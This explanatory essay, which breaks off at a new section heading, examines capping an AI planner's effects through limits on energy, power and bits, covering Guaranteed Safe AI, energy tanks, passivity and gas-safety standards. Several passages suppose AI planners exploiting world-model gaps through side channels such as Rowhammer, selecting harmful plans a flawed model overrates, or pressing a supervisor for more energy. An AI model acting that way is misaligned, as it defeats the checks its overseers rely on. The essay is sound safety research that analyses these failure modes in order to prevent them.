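# Bounding an AI planner's effects through physical limits on energy and information flow

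## What problem are limits on energy and information meant to solve?

A planner is an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions, or a message, to reach a goal. One way to keep a planner safe is to check each plan before the planner acts on it. A checking program predicts the plan's outcomes using a world model, a mathematical description of the planner's surroundings, and blocks the plan unless every predicted outcome is acceptable. But the world model always leaves some things out, and a plan that passes the check can still do harm through one of them.

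Limits on energy and information are a proposed alternative to trying to predict everything a plan might do. Engineers would cap a few quantities they can meter at the machine: the energy it delivers, the force and speed of its motors, and the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) the planner takes in or sends out. These caps are meant to hold even when the world model leaves something out. Control engineers have long reasoned about machines in terms of energy, and the mathematics of bits goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication. Combining the two to safeguard AI planners is still mostly a proposal.

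### How a plan can pass the check and still do harm

Suppose a planner in a chemistry laboratory runs a robot arm that moves flasks, pours, stirs and switches on hotplates. After each experiment, the planner also names which of 1,024 candidate compounds the laboratory should make next. Its world model covers the arm's joints, the positions of the glassware, the temperature of each flask and the reactions the chemists expect, but not the solvent vapour that has been leaking into the room from a badly closed bottle.

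The check goes like this. The planner proposes a plan π. The world model supplies a set W of situations that fit the sensor readings and, for each situation w in W, a prediction of what π would lead to. A safety specification φ sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones: for instance, the arm must stay out of the space where people stand, and no flask may exceed 80 °C. The verifier then looks for a proof that

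for every w in W, φ(outcome of π in w) is true.

If it finds a proof, the arm moves. If it finds none, the plan goes no further.

Such a proof applies to the real laboratory only if the laboratory behaves like one of the situations in W. Here it doesn't, because the air is clean in every situation in W, while the real air contains flammable vapour. The verifier can correctly prove that switching on a hotplate breaks no rule in any of those situations, yet a spark from the hotplate's thermostat can still ignite the vapour and set fire to the room. The vapour is an omitted variable, meaning a feature of the real surroundings that the world model does not represent and that can affect the outcome.

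Engineers meet this gap in ordinary work. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool explored every state the design could reach and ruled out design errors for all legal inputs. It did not guarantee that every transistor would work or that the landing would succeed. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concludes more generally that a proof about an AI may not hold for its real behaviour, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

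Omitted variables matter more as planners get better at planning. A planner that repeats last week's movements will mostly stay where the model has already proved accurate, but one that searches millions of plans for the best score will tend to find plans that the model overrates. Suppose the laboratory scores its planner on compounds finished per day. Leaving flasks open over a hotplate dries the product fastest, and a model that omits vapour gives it no penalty, so a thorough search will select it without any ill will on the planner's part.

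Inaccuracies in a formal model are more dangerous if the AI system is motivated to break its constraints. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that such a system would steer towards states in which the model is inaccurate and exploit the inaccuracy. He cited a case in which one virtual machine recovered a secret cryptographic key from another on the same computer through traces in a shared instruction cache, even though the two machines were separate in the formal model. Omohundro later gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until neighbouring bits flip. A proof about the program's logic doesn't prevent this, because the attack works on the electrical layer underneath.

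### Guaranteed Safe AI and its scale of world models

The best-known framework for checking plans in this way is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof certificate which other people can audit. The framework leaves open how good each part is, and for world models it offers a scale:

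- Level 0: there is no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which describe what causes what and how likely it is. People can test the system by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed.
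- Level 3: human experts audit the causal models in full.
- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical law.
- Level 5: there is no world model, and the safety claim has to hold in all possible worlds.

Physical caps fit between level 4 and level 5. A level 4 model of the laboratory would still be a model of particular things, such as flasks, reactions and air currents, and someone could leave one out. A cap on delivered energy requires only that energy is conserved, the meter reads correctly, and the boundary around the machine has no side channel, meaning a route by which energy or information can cross without passing the meter. If those conditions are met, the cap holds whether or not the room contains vapour. It falls short of level 5 because someone can describe a world in which energy appears from nowhere. A cap on bits is a little closer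 to level 5 because part of it is just counting. A planner that can send only one of 1,024 messages cannot send a 1,025th. But the cap still depends on a claim about the world, that the message line is the only way out.

The drawback of this generality is that the guarantee covers only a measured quantity. Knowing that the arm delivers at most 5 joules doesn't establish that nobody will get hurt. That also requires a premise about what 5 joules can do in this particular room, and something like the vapour would make such a premise false.

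Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI have other answers to the problem of omitted variables. One, from the discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that the world model only has to predict the variables that matter to the safety specification, within the range of outputs the AI may produce. This makes the task much smaller, but it assumes that somebody already knows which variables matter, and in the laboratory nobody had thought of the vapour. Another answer is a runtime monitor, which compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and switches control to a more cautious backup when they diverge. A monitor would help if the laboratory had a vapour sensor, but without one, every reading would match the model's predictions until the fire started.

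### Sound bounds, loose bounds and vacuous ones

The framework handles ignorance mainly through sound over-approximation. For example, a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without giving its exact value. That statement is true whether the real temperature is 12 or 49, and if the danger starts at 80 degrees, it is enough for the verifier to rule it out. For safety, the model must be sound, which means that everything it implies is true. It doesn't have to be complete, which would mean that it implies everything that is true.

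Over-approximation can make intractable problems manageable. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person might require simulating the whole body, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell, of about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A proposed test for screening DNA orders would instead compare each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the outer membrane of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pairing could let the virus in. If no pairing could, the virus cannot infect. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, as sound methods usually reject some acceptable cases.

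A bound can be sound, meaning that it always contains the true value, and still be too loose to be useful. Omohundro gives an example from interval arithmetic, a technique for computing guaranteed ranges. Let x be any number between 0 and 1, and ask for the range of x − x. The simplest version of the technique treats the two x's as unrelated, so it computes 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and returns the range from −1 to 1. The true answer is always 0, so this range is sound but far too wide. In the extreme case, a bound is vacuous, which means it is sound but rules nothing out, as in "the probability of a fire is at most 1". Cleverer methods narrow the range in simple cases like x − x, but critics doubt that anyone can get sound and non-vacuous bounds for environments as complex as those AI systems will work in.

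Over-approximation also can't account for variables missing from the model, only for those whose values are unknown. This matters in the laboratory, where someone can specify that vapour concentration is between 0 and 5 per cent only if they have thought of vapour. A cap on energy or information avoids this problem by bounding a total to which every variable is subject, whether or not the model includes it. How useful the cap is depends on how far one can trust the physics behind that total.

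### How much confidence physics gives

In August 2024 Omohundro argued at length with readers of an essay sceptical of formal verification. The essay had said that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that fundamental physics does, for everyday purposes. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim covers energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, far above the less than 10 electronvolts involved in chemical bonds, and excludes black holes, neutron stars and the early universe. Part of Omohundro's confidence came from a few very general principles, including conservation of energy and locality (things act directly only on what is next to them), which he said every experiment so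 far has confirmed.

One reader offered to bet against Omohundro at high odds. The reader pointed out that energetic particles, such as cosmic rays, do turn up in daily life. More importantly, nobody can compute what the Standard Model predicts for most everyday phenomena, so a conflict between theory and everyday observation could go unnoticed. A well-educated person given only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under high pressure. Engineers use approximations made for each application, then overbuild to allow for what the approximations miss. A participant with experience in molecular simulation sided with Omohundro, arguing that the steps from particle physics up to fluids and solids lose accuracy in ways that physicists understand and can check.

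Omohundro had a fair reply about cosmic rays. The Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of magnets to reach collisions of 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts, so an adversary would have great difficulty leaving the regime in which the theory has been so successful. The point about computation is harder to answer, and it seems to me mostly right for level 4 models. It applies much less to physical caps, because a cap on energy depends only on energy being conserved, not on predicting how water freezes or how vapour drifts. Overbuilding is also a reasonable description of what a cap does.

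Another objection was that calculation cannot predict a complex system far into the future, since even the motion of three bodies under gravity is unpredictable over long periods. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove things, and gave the example of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, which obeys m·a = −k·x, where x is the displacement and a the acceleration. Its total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the velocity. E changes at the rate v·(m·a + k·x), and by the equation of motion the term in brackets is zero, so E is constant. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the mass never gets further from its resting point than √(2E/k). With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that limit is 10 centimetres, and finding it requires no simulation. If unmodelled disturbances add at most 1 more joule, the mass still stays within about 14 centimetres, whatever those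 disturbances are.

The calculation needs the starting energy. More generally, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans, for example, depends on the initial state of human cells, which physical law alone does not determine. Similarly, conservation of energy limits a fire in the laboratory to the energy the arm delivers plus the energy already stored in the room, but the meter on the arm measures only the energy delivered.

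### Where the proposal came from

The oldest of these statements is in Omohundro's 2011 slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, which list formal properties he wanted early AI systems to have, including that a program use only specified resources and run only on specified hardware. He also warned in the slides that proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model. In 2013 Omohundro repeated the list and added that, as a fallback, a system should shut itself down if any environmental reading leaves tightly specified bounds. He also noted that designers can constrain physical systems only probabilistically, because a cosmic ray may flip a memory bit. His 2014 journal article, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, describes the aim as systems that are provably safe but limited.

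These resource limits resemble an energy budget, but they had a different purpose. Omohundro expected goal-directed systems to gather resources, and he wanted to stop them from gaining more. He also linked resources to physical power, arguing that a system with too little matter or free energy (energy available to do work) can neither defend itself nor attack another successfully. His argument concerns conflict between powerful systems and gives no figure for how much energy a robot arm may put into a room.

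*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) comes closer to the language of physical limits. It compares its proposed hardware, which would not run any program without a safety proof, to a law of nature. The hardware could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could run a perpetual motion machine. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the aim was to make harm impossible according to the laws of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro's concrete suggestions include chips that stop without a steady supply of digital tokens, machines that work only in permitted places, and a rule that each program get only the information and resources it needs. They also list, as an open problem, how to bound the errors that arise when a computation is used to represent a physical system. None of these proposals sets a budget, in joules or bits, for a planner's effects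 on its surroundings. Later defences of Guaranteed Safe AI address information limits more directly, suggesting that a system's answer be confined to a single bit.

### The quantities themselves

Energy is the capacity to do work, measured in joules. Lifting a one-kilogram flask by one metre takes about 9.8 joules. An energy budget caps the total energy a machine may deliver over a task, and some robot controllers enforce one with a running account called an energy tank.

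Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts (joules per second). Sixty joules spread over a minute is 1 watt, about what a small torch uses. The same 60 joules in a thousandth of a second is 60,000 watts. A machine can therefore stay within its energy limit and still deliver a violent jolt, which is why designers also set a power limit.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so naming one of 1,024 compounds takes 10 bits. When some options are more likely than others, the average information is lower. Shannon's entropy formula gives this average as H = −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option, summed over all options. A bit budget caps how many bits a planner may send, per message or over time.

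Channel capacity is the greatest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. It is given by C = max I(X;Y), where I(X;Y) is the number of bits of information that the received signal Y provides about the sent signal X, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing what to send. A wire that flips 11 per cent of its bits at random has a capacity of about half a bit for each bit sent, whatever code is used. In the laboratory, the line that carries the planner's choice must carry 10 bits per experiment, or 240 bits a day at one experiment an hour.

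## What does a limit on delivered energy guarantee?

If engineers cap the energy a machine can deliver, the energy available to do damage in its surroundings is at most that cap plus whatever the surroundings could already release. This bound follows from conservation of energy.

### The energy balance

In the chemistry laboratory, draw a boundary around everything except the robot arm and one technician. The arm passes energy into this region wherever it touches something. The power at a point of contact is the force F times the velocity v, so the energy the arm delivers between time 0 and time T is

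E = ∫₀ᵀ F·v dt.

Let D be the energy that passes from the region into the technician during the same period. Let Q be the energy that leaves in other ways, such as heat through the walls, and let H be the energy stored in the region. The change in the store equals what came in minus what went out:

H(T) − H(0) = E − D − Q.

Since Q is not negative, rearranging gives

D ≤ E + [H(0) − H(T)].

The bracket is the energy the region has given up from its own store. It can never exceed the available storage A, the most energy that anything could extract from the region in its starting state. Therefore

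D ≤ E + A.

If the arm also strikes the technician directly, the energy of that strike comes out of the same budget, so the bound still holds as long as E includes all the energy the arm delivers.

Suppose the budget is 5 joules and the only store of energy in the room is a one-kilogram flask on a shelf 1.5 metres up. The flask can release 14.7 joules by falling to the floor, so the technician can receive at most 19.7 joules. We can calculate this bound without knowing the friction of the shelf, the shape of the flask or the arm's exact path, all of which we would need to predict whether the arm will knock the flask off.

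The bound requires a boundary without side channels. If the region contains a mains socket, the energy that flows through it must also be included on the right-hand side. Someone also has to estimate A, which is enormous in a room full of solvent.

### Why passive robots are stable

Control engineers apply the same accounting to the robot itself. Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017), in *Energy in Robotics*, start from a definition that the control theorist Jan Willems published in 1972. Let S(x) be the energy a system stores in state x, which is never negative, and let w be the power flowing into it. The system is passive if, whenever it goes from state x₀ to state x₁,

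S(x₀) + ∫ w dt ≥ S(x₁).

A passive system can never give out more energy than it stored at the start plus what it has since received. A brick, a spring and a swinging door are passive. A robot arm with a motor plugged into the mains usually isn't, because its controller can keep drawing energy from the wall and delivering it through the arm.

Now let a passive robot touch passive surroundings. Whatever power leaves one of them enters the other, so when we add the two inequalities the exchanged power cancels, leaving

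S_robot(t) + S_surroundings(t) ≤ S_robot(0) + S_surroundings(0).

The total energy of the robot and its surroundings can only stay level or fall, as friction turns some of it into heat. The pair is stable in the sense that its energy can't build up the way it does when a badly tuned robot presses on a table and begins to hammer it. The argument requires only that the surroundings be passive, so it appeals to engineers whose robots will meet objects nobody has modelled.

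Stability in this sense means only that the energy stays bounded, and the bound may still be large. It also requires the surroundings to be passive, which people and other motorised machines are not. Friction in a passive robot can absorb some added energy, but a person who keeps shoving the arm can make it move faster and faster.

### The converse

A robot that is not passive cannot be stable against all passive surroundings, because for any such robot there is some passive environment that makes the energy grow without limit. Folkertsma and Stramigioli give a proof of this, which Stramigioli first published in 2015.

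The proof constructs that environment. If a robot is not passive, there is no limit to the energy that a suitable pattern of pushes can draw out of it. The environment is a device that applies those pushes using its own stored energy, and stores all the energy the robot returns. It starts with enough energy to cover any temporary losses. The device is passive because it never creates energy, but its stored energy eventually exceeds any limit.

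Khong and van der Schaft, in *Converse passivity theorems* (2017), trace the idea to Colgate and Hogan, who proved a version in 1988 for linear systems with one input and one output. Their paper *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) proves it for a wider class and illustrates it with a mass m pushed by a motor. The mass obeys m·a = −d·v + u, where a is its acceleration, v is its velocity, u is the force from the surroundings and d is a number the controller sets. When d is positive, the controller acts like friction and the robot is passive. When d is negative, the controller pushes the mass in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy.

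If this mass is attached to a spring that loses energy as it stretches, the spring may dissipate all the energy the controller supplies, so that the motion dies away. A lossless spring can't dissipate energy, and with a mass of 1 kilogram, a stiffness of 1 newton per metre and d = −0.1 newton-seconds per metre, the total energy of the mass and spring doubles about every seven seconds. Engineers who tested this robot only against lossy springs might miss the problem.

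It is less clear how general the converse is and how much it matters. Folkertsma and Stramigioli present their theorem as applying to any system, linear or not, while Khong and van der Schaft consider it a partial result and think a fully general version is still difficult. Folkertsma and Stramigioli also concede that the problematic environment might never occur in practice. The theorem is decisive only for someone who assumes nothing about the surroundings beyond passivity. An engineer worried about omitted variables is close to that position, but it is a demanding standard for a robot that will only stack boxes.

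### How an energy tank works

A planner's controller may be a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody can inspect such a network and confirm that it is passive. Engineers can instead put a meter between the controller and the motors. The meter subtracts the energy that the motors put into the arm from an energy tank, which starts with a fixed number of joules. When the tank is empty, the controller may not add any more energy.

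Metering can be surprisingly simple. Over one control interval, Folkertsma and Stramigioli calculate the energy a motor injects as

ΔE = K·i·(q₁ − q₀),

where i is the motor current, K is the constant that converts current into torque, and q₀ and q₁ are the shaft angles at the start and end. The figure is exact, however long the interval, provided the current stays constant during it and the angle sensor sits on the motor. No model of the arm or the room enters the formula.

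In one experiment, a motor had an energy budget of 5 joules to lift a one-kilogram mass. Without friction the mass would have risen about 51 centimetres. It stopped a little lower because the gearbox used some of the energy, and the motor then held it there. When someone pulled the mass down by hand, the work they did flowed back into the tank and the motor lifted the mass again. A basic tank therefore limits net energy, so over a long task the motors can deliver more than 5 joules in total if people, gravity or springs keep returning some.

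Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, use a stricter tank that never refills. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by rewarding it for success over many attempts. At each control step of length Δt, with E joules in the tank and a power limit P_max, their safety layer does the following:

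1. It takes the force the policy asks for, multiplies it by the arm's current velocity, and drops the sign. The result is the requested power p.
2. It computes two ratios: P_max/p, the share of the request that the power limit allows, and E/(p·Δt), the share that the tank can pay for.
3. It sets a scaling factor γ equal to the smallest of these two ratios and 1.
4. It multiplies the policy's command by γ and sends the result to the robot.
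5. It subtracts γ·p·Δt from the tank.

Suppose the policy's command requires 20 watts at each step, the power limit is 10 watts, the tank holds 2 joules and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. In the first step, the power limit allows 10/20 = 0.5 of the required power, and the tank has enough energy for 2/(20 × 0.1) = 1, or all of it. γ is the smaller ratio, 0.5, so the robot runs at 10 watts and uses 1 joule from the tank. In the second step, both ratios are 0.5, and the robot uses the last joule. In the third step, the tank is empty, so γ is 0 and the command drops to zero.

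The layer drops the sign of the power, which makes the tank easy to reason about because the total energy drawn from it can never exceed what it held at the start. The drawback is that braking drains the tank as much as pushing does.

The guarantee applies to the power the layer calculates, and the real arm's power can differ. When Huang and colleagues ran the system on a physical arm, the measured power at the wrist exceeded the limit 2.3 per cent of the time, probably because the force at a contact depends on what the arm hits as well as on the motors. The arm may also hold energy that didn't come from the tank, for example if it starts in a raised position, and a careful engineer would add that energy to the budget.

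### Why a budget also needs a power limit

Without the power limit, the policy in the example would have used its 2 joules in a single step. A fuller tank would allow a far more violent jolt, and the robot would still count as passive. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) warn of this kind of sudden release in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. They dispute the common claim that passivity is necessary for safety and add that it isn't sufficient either.

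Designers could make the tank small, but a tank that is too small empties before the robot finishes its task. Adding a power limit helps because the tank can then hold enough energy for the whole task while the robot can draw only a little at any moment. However, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe one recent tank design that can't enforce chosen ceilings on both power and energy at the same time.

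A power limit on the motors also doesn't limit the power of a collision. An arm can build up 2 joules over 0.2 seconds at 10 watts, then hit something and release all 2 joules in a hundredth of a second, which is 200 watts. The energy budget limits how much energy the collision can deliver, while the power limit restricts how quickly the arm can build up that energy, giving people and other safety systems time to react.

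Energy and power together don't determine how much a contact hurts, because pain also depends on the area of contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle concentrates the energy on a tiny area and causes sharp pain, while the ball spreads it out and may cause none. A safety case therefore has to specify the contact area separately.

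### Training robots under an energy limit

A tank that interrupts a robot in mid-task makes it less useful, so researchers have tried letting policies learn with the limit in place. An early example, *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023), describes two simulations. In the first, the researchers measured the most energy a ready-made door-opening policy used in 100 normal attempts, then gave the policy a tank holding that amount, without retraining it. When an outside force disturbed the arm, the original policy kept using energy without limit, while the version with the tank stopped when the tank was empty. An empty tank also signalled that the task was not going as usual.

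The second simulation used the energy tank during training. The task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, and an attempt ended as soon as the tank was empty. Policies trained this way reached the same score as policies trained without a limit, almost 2,500, and held the pendulum equally close to upright. They also used less energy when run after training. During training, the unlimited policies at times used almost 50 times as much energy as the limited ones. The limited policies learned more slowly, because they learned less from attempts that ended early. A pendulum is a very simple machine, however, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on tasks with more contact.

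Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, tried a harder problem. Their robot arm had to find its way out of a maze without a camera, by touching the walls. At each step the policy chose how far to move and how stiffly to hold its position. They compared four ways of combining learning with an energy limit:

| Approach | Energy limits during training | Tank and power limit while running |
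|---|---|---|
| Passivity-agnostic | No | No |
| Passivity-filtered | No | Yes |
| Passivity-aware | Yes | No |
| Passivity-ensured | Yes | Yes |

Only the approaches that use an energy tank at run time guarantee passivity. A passivity-aware policy is trained by ending any attempt that crosses a limit, but as a neural network, it can still cross the limit in an unfamiliar situation.

Zhang and colleagues first tested each policy in 300 simulated runs under the limits it had trained with. Each policy also had to keep the contact force below 40 newtons.

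| Limits in training and testing | Runs completed | Violations in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No energy limit | 100% | None |
| 8 joules | 99.3% | 2 of the force limit |
| 4 joules | 91.3% | 26 of the energy budget |
| 8 joules and 0.7 watts | 62% | 7 of the energy budget |

A generous energy budget barely lowered the success rate, and halving the budget lowered it by about eight percentage points. Adding a power limit reduced it much more, to 62 per cent. That figure is an average over three separately trained policies whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Around 114 runs failed, but only 7 broke a limit, so in most of the failures the robot stayed within its limits and didn't get out of the maze. The likely reason is that the power limit stopped the policy from changing its stiffness quickly and made it too cautious to explore, as Zhang and colleagues saw in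 training.

Every policy then ran under the same limits of 6 joules and 0.5 watts. Without a tank, the passivity-agnostic policy did worst, repeatedly exceeding the power limit. With the tank, no policy broke an energy limit, and the agnostic, 8-joule and 4-joule policies completed almost every run. The only remaining violations were two breaches of the force limit by the 8-joule policy. The agnostic policy did poorly without the tank partly because of the scoring, since it had solved the maze every time when energy use wasn't counted. The experiment doesn't show that the extra power would have caused damage.

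Training under a limit clearly made the policies use less energy. With the same tank in place, the agnostic policy emptied it fastest and the 4-joule policy slowest. The 8-joule policy used less energy than the agnostic one and finished slightly sooner on average, though the 4-joule policy took longer.

On a real arm with the tank running, the three kinds of policy trained under energy limits succeeded in all nine runs. The agnostic policy failed one of its three runs by pressing too hard at a turn in the maze. Three runs are too few to compare success rates, but the failure shows that a passive robot can use too much force even when the tank is working properly.

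### How much performance does passivity cost?

Engineers have argued for years about whether passive control makes robots perform worse. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Califano and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of the energy tank. They point out that the passivity requirement has nothing to do with how well a robot performs its task. It protects against the worst possible passive environment, so a designer who knows roughly what the robot will touch may be giving up speed or accuracy for no benefit. A strictly passive design also makes some tasks impossible, such as walking, because a walking robot loses energy at every step and needs a steady supply from its motors.

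Friction causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Folkertsma and Stramigioli acknowledge that in machines with a lot of friction, strict passivity can spoil positioning accuracy or make the arm slow to settle, because the tank supplies energy that only warms the gears. They use a supervising program to add energy to the tank when the task requires it. This works, but the guarantee then depends on how much energy the supervisor adds. If it adds 5 joules for each of 24 experiments a day, the daily limit is 120 joules. If the planner can get the supervisor to add more on every request, there is effectively no limit.

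The best reply to the critics is that much of the loss comes from imposing a limit on a policy that wasn't trained with one. The results for the pendulum and the 8-joule maze policies both support this. So does an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who gave two kinds of policy the same tank and tested them in a real maze a metre long. One planned smooth movements over a whole stretch and succeeded 89 per cent of the time. The other chose a new velocity at every step, which triggered the tank often and made its movement hesitant, and it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Since both policies had the tank, the experiment doesn't measure how much the tank itself reduces performance, but it does suggest that the loss depends heavily on the policy. Huang and colleagues still list their fixed budget as a weakness that may reduce performance.

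A mild penalty on energy use need not reduce a robot's success rate. Otani, Taketsugu and Ukita (2026), in *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, retrained a policy for 12 simulated tasks with a penalty for mechanical work. Average work fell from 208.8 to 204.4 joules, and the success rate rose from 86.2 to 86.9 per cent. The saving was only about 2 per cent, though, and a penalty discourages energy use without guaranteeing a maximum for any single run.

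Another option is to relax the passivity requirement where it does little good. *Robust Semi-passive Velocity Field Control with Boundedness Guarantees for Safe Interaction* (2026) describes a controller that must be passive while the robot's stored energy is above a chosen level but may add energy below it. The robot can then keep moving indefinitely without building up enough energy for a heavy blow. However, this controller does not cap total energy over time, so the robot could still do harm gradually, by heating something or by lifting one weight after another onto a shelf.

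On this evidence, training recovers most of the loss when the budget is somewhat larger than the task needs, but much less when the budget is tight. The 62 per cent figure suggests that a tight power limit can cause a larger loss than a tight budget. All of these experiments used short tasks chosen in advance, with limits tuned by trial and error. A planner that takes on new tasks every day would need someone to set the right budget for each.

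### Harm that needs little energy

A cap on energy does not prevent harm that takes less energy than the cap allows, and many kinds of harm take very little. Pressing a switch with 5 newtons through 3 millimetres takes 0.015 joules, and if the switch belongs to a hotplate, the mains supplies the energy that heats it. Tipping a few drops of the wrong reagent into a flask takes about as little, and letting go of a flask uses none of the arm's energy budget.

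A limit on delivered energy also doesn't limit steady force. Power is force times velocity, so an arm that presses on something without moving delivers no energy and doesn't drain the tank, however hard it presses. Reaching that force also takes little energy if the object is stiff. Squeezing a part with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre until the force reaches 100 newtons takes F²/2k, or 0.05 joules. An arm with a budget of 5 joules could crush something fragile and then hold it for an hour. Engineers therefore need a separate limit on force, like the 40-newton limit in the maze.

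The laboratory's planner also names the next compound to make, a task that hardly involves the arm. The signal uses a negligible amount of energy, and the chemists then supply all the energy needed to make the compound.

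## Which machines are already certified by limits on energy, force or speed?

Electrical instruments for explosive atmospheres, robots that work beside people and drones that fly over people all have to meet limits on energy, force or pressure. Setting these limits required finding out how much energy or force the gas or the human body can take. An inspector can then apply them without predicting which wire will break or who will walk into the robot. Control engineers have also studied what limits on a machine's motors guarantee when an attacker controls them. Those guarantees require a model of the machine.

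### Circuits too weak to ignite gas

In a refinery or coal mine, a spark from a damaged cable may ignite flammable gas that has leaked into the air. Intrinsic safety means designing a circuit so that it never has enough energy to ignite the gas, either by sparking or by getting hot. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the rules in its standard IEC 60079-11. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2006 edition unchanged as *IS/IEC 60079-11* (2008), and the IEC published a new edition in 2023.

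Some gases ignite much more easily than others, so a companion standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 60079-0*, groups equipment by the gas it may be exposed to. In the table below, the ignition energies for propane, ethylene and hydrogen come from a manufacturer's guide, EXHEAT's *Classifications for Electrical Apparatus in Gas Atmospheres*, and the methane value is the one engineers usually quote. A microjoule (µJ) is a millionth of a joule.

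| Group | Typical gas | Smallest spark that ignites it | Most energy a protective switch may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (mines) | Methane | about 280 µJ | 260 µJ |
| IIA | Propane | 180 µJ | 160 µJ |
| IIB | Ethylene | 60 µJ | 80 µJ |
| IIC | Hydrogen | 20 µJ | 20 µJ |

These amounts of energy are tiny. Lifting a one-kilogram flask by a metre takes about 490,000 times as much energy as the smallest spark that ignites hydrogen.

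The last column applies to a switch that short-circuits the power supply when it detects a fault. The switch takes a moment to act, and the limit covers the energy that gets through in that moment. For ethylene the limit is higher than the ignition energy, presumably because only part of the energy ends up in the gas. Comparing two numbers is therefore not enough to certify a circuit. Unless the circuit is simple enough to check against published curves, testers try to ignite gas with it:

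1. They fill a chamber with the most easily ignited mixture of the test gas and air, such as 21 per cent hydrogen.
2. They check the spark apparatus, in which tungsten wires turn against a cadmium disc. For hydrogen, a 95-millihenry coil carrying 30 milliamps must cause an ignition within 440 turns. The coil stores ½LI², where L is its inductance and I the current, which comes to 43 µJ.
3. They connect the apparatus at each point where the circuit might break or short, and run it for 400 turns with direct current or 1,000 with alternating current.
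4. If the gas ignites even once, the circuit fails.

Testers also introduce faults. A circuit at the strictest level, "ia", must not ignite the gas even after two components have failed. Level "ib" allows for one failure, and level "ic" covers only normal operation. At the two stricter levels, testers assume that all components that don't meet the standard's construction rules have failed in the worst combination. In tests with one fault or none at these levels, they also raise the current or voltage by half. Stored energy grows with the square of either, so this gives a safety factor of 2.25 in energy.

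A common way to meet the limits is a safety barrier, a small sealed unit between the control room and the hazardous area. Its diodes limit the voltage and its resistor limits the current. With a limit of 28 volts and a resistance of 300 ohms, for example, the current can't exceed 93 milliamps and the power can't exceed 28²/(4 × 300), or 0.65 watts. Software in the control room can't change these limits. For radio transmitters, the companion standard forbids power limits that the user can set in software. An engineer who wants to cap an AI planner's electrical power has the same reason to use resistors and fuses, since software can't change the cap they set.

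Total energy alone would be a poor measure of danger, because heat escapes. The companion standard defines a "thermal initiation time", during which a spark's energy builds up in a small volume of gas faster than it can leak away. Whether the gas ignites depends on total energy for pulses shorter than this, and on power for much longer ones. For radio equipment near hydrogen, the time is 20 microseconds, and the limits are 50 µJ for short pulses and 2 watts for long ones. A 2-watt transmitter is therefore allowed to emit 172,800 joules over a day, even though a 20 µJ spark can cause an explosion.

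The power needed to ignite a gas also depends on how concentrated it is in space. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 60079-28*, which covers light, reports tests in which a beam heated a dark target in gas. Igniting hydrogen took 140 milliwatts through an optical fibre 0.06 millimetres wide, but 1,620 milliwatts through one 1.5 millimetres wide. The standard therefore limits a narrow beam to 35 milliwatts and a wide one to 5 milliwatts per square millimetre.

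To set any of these numbers, engineers had to know which gas might be present. Carbon disulphide ignited at 24 milliwatts when the beam hit coal, so the 35-milliwatt limit doesn't protect against it. Some dangers also became clear only later. IEC (2023) removed the catalytic elements of gas sensors from the scope of intrinsic safety where hydrogen may be present, because these elements can ignite hydrogen without any electrical input. The energy comes from a chemical reaction in the surroundings, so limiting the circuit can't reduce it. The new edition also requires a check on single lithium cells below 4.5 volts, some of which had produced igniting sparks when short-circuited. The 2006 edition had exempted many such cells from spark testing.

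A circuit can still do useful work under these limits. The sample labels in the 2006 edition include a pager and a transducer (a device that turns a measurement into an electrical signal) rated at 1.3 watts. That is enough to measure pressure or page a worker, but far too little to run a typical robot arm.

### Robots that may touch people

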